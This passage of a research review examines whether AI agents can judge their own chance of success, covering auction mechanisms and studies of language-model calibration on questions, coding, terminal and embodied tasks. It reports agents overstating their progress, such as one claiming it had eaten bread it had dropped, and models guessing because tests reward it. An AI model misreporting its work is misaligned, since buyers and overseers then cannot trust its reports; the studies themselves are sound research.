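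Agents asked for their probability of success may exaggerate it. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, point out that if the buyer hires whoever states the highest probability and pays a fixed sum for success, every agent with no costs will state 100%. Their solution ranks agents by stated probability × V − stated cost, where V is the value of success to the buyer. If the runner-up's score is S, the winner receives V − S on success and must pay S on failure. An agent's own statement then affects whether it wins but not what it receives or pays for each outcome, so it cannot gain by misstating what it believes.

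In their example a completed task is worth 210.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 wins. It receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so its average profit after costs is 19. The buyer ends up with 110 either way.

Porter and colleagues assume that agents know their own chances. If Agent 1 mistakenly believes it cannot fail, its score becomes 180 and it wins. It then receives 81 on success, pays 129 on failure, and loses 54 on average. The total gain from the task falls from 129 to 75. But the buyer gets 129, more than before, because the overconfident agent bears the whole loss. The payment rule removes any reason to lie, but for honest mistakes it only determines who pays. It protects the buyer only if the agent's operator can pay 129.

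Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, adapt this auction to bidders with mistaken beliefs and buyers who check the work imperfectly. They suggest that each seller pay into a reserve in advance to cover such losses. They also prove a limit on the damage:

expected loss ≤ 2VL(M_ante + M_post).

V is the value of the task. M_ante is the size of the error in the least accurate bidder's belief about how the buyer will judge its work, and M_post is the size of the buyer's own checking error. L converts these errors into probabilities. The factor of 2 is there because the auction may overrate the winner and underrate the best agent at the same time. If checking is perfect and no stated probability is off by more than 10 points, the auction loses at most 2 on a task worth 10. Small errors often lead the auction to choose the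 wrong agent, but it doesn't lose much value because they can only reverse a close contest. In the paper's simulated market, the two best bidders differ by 0.44 on a task worth 20. But because M_ante depends on the worst bidder, one badly overconfident agent is enough to make the guarantee weak.

### The winner's curse

Competition can hurt the winning bidder even when no bidder is overconfident on average. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971 after noticing that oil companies had earned less than they expected from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains it with a tract of land that is worth the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate how much oil the tract holds, some too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most,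 so the winner is likely to have overestimated. It then either loses money or earns less than it expected. A formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* confirmed that a company's estimates can be right on average across all tracts and still be too high for the tracts it wins.

In one experiment that Thaler describes, business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. The winner's curse tends to get worse with more bidders. In another set of auctions, groups of three to five people made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders, whereas groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. The curse also arises where the lowest bid wins, as in bidding for building contracts. In laboratory auctions of this kind, construction managers did no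 better than students.

The size of the effect depends on how much the estimates vary. According to the textbook section *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, the highest of two estimates exceeds the average by 0.56 standard deviations, the highest of five by 1.16 and the highest of ten by 1.54. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of repairing the web shop, and their estimates are correct on average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The most optimistic agent will typically estimate its chance at about 82%. With the cost of $0.10 and penalty of $2 used above, it bids about $0.57, but it needs $1 to break even. If the owner pays the bid, the agent loses about $0.30 per job on average.

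Rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by taking into account that winning is a sign of having overestimated, so they bid more cautiously as rivals join. Hong and colleagues found that in many New Jersey state procurement auctions, more competition raised the median cost to the state, as this reasoning predicts. An AI agent could make the same correction if it knew how many rivals it had and how much its estimates tend to err.

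The tract in the oil example holds the same oil whoever wins, whereas agents differ in their chance of completing a repair. The most confident bidder may therefore be the most capable one, and this is more likely when the agents' abilities vary more than their errors in judging them. When several similar models compete, these errors can easily decide the result. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation, where each model bid separately, the most overconfident of six won far more often than the rest.

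Competition also changes who is harmed when an agent misjudges its own ability. A lone overconfident bidder harms itself and perhaps the buyer, but one with rivals also takes the job from an agent that would have done it better. An underconfident agent loses the job to another bidder, and the buyer may never notice. Buyers therefore mostly see the errors of agents that promised too much.

### Adverse selection

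Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, describe the curse as a kind of adverse selection, because the auction selects for estimates that are too high. Adverse selection is an older term from insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to claim on it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the idea to explain how hidden quality can destroy a market, with used cars as the example.

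In Akerlof's used-car model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows x. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. The average quality of these cars is 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who won't pay 1. If the price falls, owners withdraw the better cars that remain, and the average car on offer is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

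*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers agents that hire other agents from public directories. In one example, a planning agent reviewing a contract hires another agent to summarise the clauses on who must compensate whom. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model and returns a fluent but wrong summary. If buyers cannot tell such agents from good ones, good agents that cost more to run will leave the market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that new agents are especially exposed to this problem because they have little public record and benchmark scores are an imperfect substitute.

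Akerlof's sellers, however, know the quality of the cars they sell. He remarks that if buyers and sellers had the same estimate of each car's quality, trade would continue, even if the estimates were uncertain. By that reasoning, a market need not collapse if its agents know no more about their own abilities than buyers do, but it would use only what the buyers already knew.

In a third case, overconfident agents drive out better ones. Suppose the going price is $0.50, with the same cost and penalty as before, so an agent should accept only if its chance of success is at least 84%. An agent that correctly puts its chance at 80% leaves, while one that has a 60% chance but believes it has 93% stays. Worse sellers also drive out better ones in Akerlof's model, but there the owner of a bad car profits from selling it and so has reason to do it again. The overconfident agent loses about 60 cents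 per job, so this market could correct itself if whoever pays the losses traces them to the agent and withdraws it or adjusts its bids.

### Do agents have anything private to report?

The case for bidding depends on buyers being unable to learn everything useful from records of a few leading models. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that such records are not enough, because success and cost depend on the particular task and on the whole agent, not just its model. Hayek's remark about statistics supports their argument. A pass rate groups simple log-in faults with obscure ones, and it may no longer apply once the operator changes the tools. Keeping records for every version of every agent on every kind of task would soon become impractical.

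Chen, Xin and colleagues argue that with a central router, the buyer bears the risk of failure while the providers know more about their models, so it makes sense to ask the providers for forecasts and have them share that risk. In their experiments, though, the forecasts came from small neural networks trained on past questions, which a buyer with the same records could also have trained. Allocation improved further when the researchers gave the bidders extra information, such as results on similar earlier questions. Bidders' private information is clearly valuable, but here it came from records, not from a model's judgement of itself.

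A market's gains or losses depend heavily on how accurately models assess themselves. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) calculates that an auction among 110 models would achieve about 99% of the best possible result if each model knew its own value for a question before bidding. *Agora* (2026) reports that an auction using uncorrected confidence did worse than a single model on several benchmarks.

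*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, 2014) describes auctions that combine several parties' estimates of an agent's chance of success, so the agent's own estimate need not decide the result. That estimate is still useful if it draws on information the others lack, such as notes its operator stored from earlier repairs to the same log-in system.

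## Experiments on single questions: does a model know what it can answer?

Single questions are the easiest way to test whether a model can judge its own ability, because researchers can ask thousands of them and mark the answers automatically. The best-known early experiments are in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked at Anthropic and used models far weaker than today's. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training.

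A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers first used this to measure confidence, instead of asking the model for a percentage. They showed it multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. In the largest model, these probabilities matched how often the answers were correct well across many subjects. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse.

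### Estimates before and after answering

For questions without answer options, Kadavath and colleagues first had the model write an answer. They showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the estimate that the answer was right, which they called P(True). P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers when the prompt contained no examples. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer.

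Before answering a question, the model estimated the probability that it would answer correctly, which the researchers called P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer many trivia questions 30 times each, with some randomness, and counted the correct answers. If 20 of the 30 were correct, P(IK) should be about 67%. They then added an output to the network and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions.

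The table shows how well P(IK) distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The model counted as able to answer a question if more than half of the 30 answers were right. The second column is for a version trained on the first four subjects. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems.

| Subject | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four subjects |
|---|---|---|
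| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Discrimination learned on trivia carried over to arithmetic but only weakly to the other subjects. Calibration carried over less well, and the model was mostly underconfident on new subjects. On the stories it gave low chances to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Training on more subjects fixed this, but on the maths problems it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. An operator who has checked an agent's estimates on one kind of work therefore can't assume they will hold on another.

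P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant text to a trivia question or a useful hint to a maths problem, although they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without such help. This is encouraging for agents, whose chance of success depends heavily on the information available to them.

### What later training changes

Most of these models had only been pre-trained, that is, trained to predict text. Companies then train models further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's answers on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before and after this further training. Before it, the probabilities the model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards, the match was much worse.

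Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in a model trained on human preferences. They largely restored its calibration on three tests by dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information behind it.

A model's calibration seems to depend on how it was trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a model from the French company Mistral. The original and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on preferences. The explanation is that pre-training and imitation use proper scoring rules, which, like the Brier score, reward a model most for matching the true probabilities, while this kind of preference training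 does not.

All these probabilities come from inside the model. An agent that bids for work will usually state its confidence in words, and stated confidence can be less informative. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated more than 80% confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. The models' internal probabilities were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

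### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models guess like this partly because tests reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises a model's expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. Developers who train models to score well on such tests therefore teach them to guess.

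If a wrong answer costs c points, answering pays on average only when

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. The web-shop agent faces the same kind of choice when failure carries a penalty, but it must also cover the cost of the attempt.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to ordinary tests and stating the threshold in the instructions, since a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. A tester could then vary the threshold and check whether the model declines the right questions each time.

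Guessing is not always a fault, though. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that independently tests AI models, points out that an attempt can be useful even if it might not work, for example in coding new features. If the shop's tests reliably catch bad repairs, a failed attempt wastes only computation.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' own test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience*, does penalise wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software and other fields, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and declining neither gains nor loses any, so by the formula above, answering raises a model's expected score when its chance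 of being right is over 50%.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate on the current version, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, came next at 8%.

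A model with a high rate can still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, but only about one in eight of the answers it gave. A low rate doesn't show self-knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis.

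The rate depends both on how well a model can tell what it knows and on how willing it is to answer when in doubt. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the original questions correctly, but their rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%. Grok 4 may have been better at recognising what it didn't know, or it may have been more cautious. Telling these apart requires either a stated probability for every question or a test that varies the penalty for wrong answers. An agent that takes on jobs it can't do harms the buyer in either case, but a penalty will help only if the agent can tell which jobs those are.

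### Comparisons with people

People misjudge themselves too, so *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on the same tasks. In five studies, participants and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified sketches and answered two sets of trivia questions. The chatbots were free versions available between 2023 and 2025.

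The researchers compared how many items each participant expected to get right with how many they actually got right. The chatbots' errors were smaller than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equal in 4 and larger in 7. The chatbots' discrimination was better than people's in 10 of 28 comparisons, equal in 14 and worse in 4. Matching people is a low standard here. On one set of trivia questions, people's AUROC was 0.50, so their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

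The sketch game shows a clearer difference. Each player tried to identify 20 sketches and estimated their score before and after the game, without learning which guesses were right. The table gives averages for 164 people and for 30 games played by each chatbot.

| Player | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
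| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate after the game, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch per game on average, but it still estimated afterwards that it had identified most of the sketches. But Claude Haiku 3.5 improved its estimates after both sets of trivia questions.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found that answering first can make estimates worse. They gave GPT-4o questions in groups of ten. In one condition it answered them and estimated how many it had got right, and in another it only estimated how many it could answer. On expert-level chemistry, its calibration error was 31 points when it answered first and 16 when it did not. On high-school biology, which was easy for it, the errors were 5 and 6 points. The researchers suspect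 that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but have not established why.

Earlier research found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o was right 31% of the time and stated an average confidence of 87%. The comparison with people is loose because the original human questions were unavailable, so the models answered different ones.

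The models also expressed more confidence when told to play an expert and less when told to play a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed. An operator who tells a coding agent that it is a brilliant engineer might therefore lead it to bid for jobs it should decline.

### One answer or many

A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so even a perfect estimate of its accuracy has a Brier score above zero when scored against single answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% scores 0.24 on average. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, propose comparing the estimate with the model's expected accuracy on the question instead, and call agreement between the two "capability calibration". If μ is the share of correct answers over very many tries, the error on each question is (stated probability − μ)². This leaves out μ(1 −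 μ), the part of the ordinary Brier score that comes from the randomness of the answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on a target of this kind, the share of 30 answers that were right.

An agent needs this kind of estimate to set a price, and can also use it to work out what further attempts are worth. If attempts are independent and each has a chance μ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. A model with a 30% chance on each attempt therefore has a 76% chance of at least one success in four attempts.

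Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 competition-level maths problems with the model Qwen3-8B. They compared an ideal forecaster, which knew whether one answer was right, with a small classifier trained to estimate μ from the model's internal activity. In predicting whether at least one of 64 attempts would succeed, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.154 and the classifier 0.013. Knowing the result of one attempt was a poor guide to the other 63. Using either the classifier's estimates or the model's stated confidence to decide which problems got more attempts solved more problems than spreading the same number of attempts evenly.

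### Why long tasks may be different

Good estimates on single questions may not carry over to tasks that take many steps. Kadavath and colleagues found a hint of this in 2022. P(True) became more accurate if the model first saw several of its own answers to the same question, but this helped less when the answers were long pieces of code or mathematical reasoning.

Small errors in an agent's estimate of each step can also add up to a large error about the whole job. Suppose a repair takes 20 independent steps, and all of them must succeed. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the repair has an 82% chance, but at 95% per step it has only a 36% chance. An agent that expected 99% per step when the true figure was 95% would overestimate its chance of completing the repair by 46 percentage points. Real agents can improve their chances by noticing and correcting some of their mistakes, but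 then they also have to predict how well they will do that.

Estimating an agent's chance of success through repeated attempts is also expensive when tasks are long. Kadavath and colleagues could collect 30 answers to every trivia question because each answer was short. At $10 per attempt, 30 attempts at the web-shop repair would cost $300, for a job that pays $40. An agent would have to rely on results from similar jobs and on what it learns after starting work, such as a test result or an unexpected error message.

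## Experiments on long tasks: forecasts of success before, during and after the work

An agent repairing a web shop may take dozens of steps, and it can learn more about the job from each one. Researchers have therefore asked agents to forecast their success before they start, while they work and after they finish. Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because automatic tests can show whether the agent succeeded.

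### Forecasts before the work

In experiments published in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues first gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in a single attempt, and warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately from making the forecast. The researchers switched off the private reasoning that newer models can do before they reply, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its forecast.

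Every model was overconfident, but most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and better at telling which tasks they would solve. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several made that distinction better than most of the Claude models.

In February 2026 Kaddour and colleagues reported results for much larger jobs. Three leading models of the time attempted 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. Separate copies of each model, which could read and search the code but not run it, then estimated the chance of success. The table gives their mean forecasts, with the AUROC in brackets.

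| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
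| After, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Before starting work, all three models forecast success rates at least twice their actual rates. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. Under the web-shop contract, which pays $40 for a success when an attempt costs $10, Gemini's forecasts imply a profit of nearly $30 per job, but at its actual success rate it would lose an average of $1.20. If it set its own price from these forecasts, it would charge $10.10 for a success, but it would need about $45 to break even.

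Consulting several models would not have helped. The three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a system or processing data. The tasks came from two sets, OpenThoughts-TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models included GLM-5.2, which is large, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer's device. Each model saw only the task's instructions and replied with a single number, and the researchers averaged five replies. They measured success over up to 32 attempts per task, so chance affected the success rates much less than in a study with one attempt per task.

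| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence | Success, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on the easier set, 0.21, but always forecasting its average success rate would have scored slightly better, at 0.20. On a task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast may have reflected how hard the task looked but not the model's own limits.

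### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues' experiment on longer tasks used 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set than SWE-bench Pro. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, each of which could make up to 70 tool calls (commands or short scripts). After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told it they would judge the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it completed the repair.

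Most models' estimates did not improve as the models learned about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Easy tasks ending early can't explain the rise in overconfidence, because when a model finished a task, the researchers counted its last estimate for all the remaining steps.

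The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap first widened and then narrowed. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they worked. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others, although the researchers had expected reasoning training to teach them to notice when their work was going wrong.

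Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work on 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's mean forecast was 17%, well below its success rate. The drop was of little use for predicting failure, because confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. An owner who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have lost good repairs as well as bad ones.

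Late in a run, an agent that rightly doubts it will succeed may still have reason to continue. If the web-shop agent has already spent $7.50 of the $10 an attempt costs, finishing costs another $2.50. With $40 at stake, finishing is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above about 6%.

Confidence may have risen in one study and fallen in the other partly because the two teams asked for estimates differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the repair for an estimate after each of its steps. Kaddour and colleagues showed a separate agent the record of an unfinished repair and told it to consider signs of confusion. The tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study were also harder.

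Agents that research a question on the web also forecast poorly partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models with freely available weights answer difficult questions using a search engine and estimate their confidence at every step. In runs of at least 11 steps, the mean AUROC was 0.60 at the halfway point and below 0.70 when a run was 90% complete, but 0.85 at the last step. The models were still badly overconfident. Their mean confidence was 77% halfway through, when their success rate was 31%, and 65% at the end.

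The researchers attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its initial 70% confidence applied to that search. It then changed its approach twice, and its confidence fell to 55% just before it found the right man. On one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the answer would be right, but the relation became clearly stronger over the next five steps. Part of this increase could be because those steps came later in the run.

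Forecasts made partway through were more useful on command-line tasks. For three of the models, halfway forecasts had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so early mistakes persist, whereas an agent can abandon a web search with nothing to undo. Their agents did change direction less often on command-line tasks. But software repairs also change files, and the halfway forecasts of Kaddour and colleagues were close to chance for two of three models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

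An agent may also misjudge what it has already done. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models control a simulated person in furnished rooms, with tasks such as finding bread, eating it and then lying down. The models received an image of what was in front of them and a list of visible objects. The simulator sometimes made actions fail or undid earlier ones, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding, which tested whether the models checked their results. At each step, the model reported which of the task's requirements it had met, whether its last action had made progress, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end.

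In the later part of their runs, all eight models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One model that had to eat bread ate an eggplant instead and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another run, the simulator made the agent drop its bread, and the model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten, although the bread was visible on the floor.

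These mistakes also affected the forecasts. When a model revised its forecast after a false report of progress, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average, and the forecast became less accurate. Most revisions improved the forecast, but in 87.5% of cases the model kept its previous one, which was usually that it would meet every requirement.

### Judging finished work

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the models judged their success no better after the work than before it, although reviewing a finished job ought to be easier than predicting how it will go. After the work, GPT and Claude had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.55, both slightly lower than before, and Gemini's fell from 0.53 to 0.51. These differences are well within the margin of error. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. That all three scores fell hints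 at a real effect but does not establish one.

The researchers suspect that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on an exact name in the browser's underlying engine that it could not look up. The reviewer saw neat code and gave an 82% chance, but the repair failed.

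Models might also be overconfident because they favour their own work. To test this, the team had GPT and Gemini each review both models' repairs on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about both sets of repairs, so favouring their own work can't explain the overconfidence.

*EmbodiedMonitor* found the opposite, with all eight models judging the outcome more accurately after the work than before it. The table shows how closely their stated confidence matched the accuracy of these judgments, and how well it ranked correct judgments above incorrect ones.

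| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
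| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Calibration improved for every model, though barely for Terra. Discrimination improved for only five of the eight, and the models still overestimated what they had achieved.

The most likely reason these results differ from the software study's is the evidence available at the end of the task. An agent told to put a key on a table can look at the table, but a reviewer that can't run a program has to predict how it will behave without seeing the tests that determine success. The repairing agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could run their code, and four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after the work than after their first step. An agent that checks web pages against the clues in a question also has direct evidence, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.85 in Li and colleagues' research tasks.

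A model that can run commands can still misjudge its work if it misreads the results. Suvarna and colleagues gave models complete logs of attempts at command-line tasks, including the output of every command, and asked them to score each attempt. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was far more accurate than its review. It had forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but it then scored 31 of the 32 as successes.

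### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer that its job was to find problems, and asking for the chance of success only afterwards. In one failed repair, an agent had changed a library catalogue so that it would fetch an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer approved the one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find problems gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its output.

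The new instruction reduced overconfidence for all three models. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is small next to a $40 job. But a reviewer can become less overconfident by spotting failures or by lowering every estimate, and only spotting failures helps an agent decide which repairs to deliver.

GPT mostly lowered its estimates across the board, by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so their order hardly changed. A statistical correction of its ordinary estimates, which needs no second review, reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. However, always stating 35% would have reduced ECE to zero, so the correction's result is less impressive than it sounds.

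For the other two models, the bug-hunting instruction may have made the estimates more informative. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so their AUROCs rose. But with only 22 and 27 successful repairs, chance could have produced these differences. Even with bug-hunting, every model's Brier skill was negative. Claude had the best Brier score, 0.26, but would have scored a better 0.20 by always stating its success rate of 27%.

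### Why the size of the error varies

Before the work, GLM-5.2 was 13 points overconfident on the easier command-line tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro was 77 points overconfident on SWE-bench Pro. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, because overconfidence grows when harder tasks lower success more than they lower forecasts. On the harder set, Suvarna and colleagues' models lowered their forecasts by nearly as much as their success fell, so their overconfidence grew by only 2 to 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of 99% suggest that it hardly adjusted for difficulty.

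Bad repairs to difficult faults may also be harder to recognise. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models judge repairs by 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the median agent's failed repairs, and the two smaller models accepted about two thirds. Acceptance rates for failed repairs were 38 to 48 percentage points higher when no other agent had repaired the fault than when every other agent had. About half of this difference remained after the analysis controlled for agent and project. This helps explain why reviewers did so badly on SWE-bench Pro.

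A forecaster that doesn't know which scaffold it will have can't allow for the scaffold's effect on its success. The prompt in *Blind Spots* described the setting only as a terminal environment. GLM-5.2's mean forecast on the easier set was about 86%. Across four scaffolds, with three runs in each, its success rate ranged from 73% to 84%. Its forecasts would therefore have been nearly right on average in the best scaffold and about 13 points too high in the worst. Qwen3.5-9B forecast about 80%, but its success rate ranged from 25% to 43%, so it would have been very overconfident in any of the four.

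The teams also asked different questions. In most of the software studies, the model estimates the chance that a repair will pass its tests. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the model first predicts which requirements it will meet, then estimates the chance that this prediction is exactly right. It can therefore report 90% confidence while predicting that it will miss a requirement and fail. For this reason, the AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.9 in that study do not show that its models would choose jobs better than the models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

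Some of the measured overconfidence comes from faulty tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests in SWE-bench Verified that require details the task never mentions. They had a model loosen these tests, then regraded 2,186 failed repairs by 30 leading agents, and 61% passed. Counting these as successes would raise an agent's success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points and lower its measured overconfidence by the same amount.

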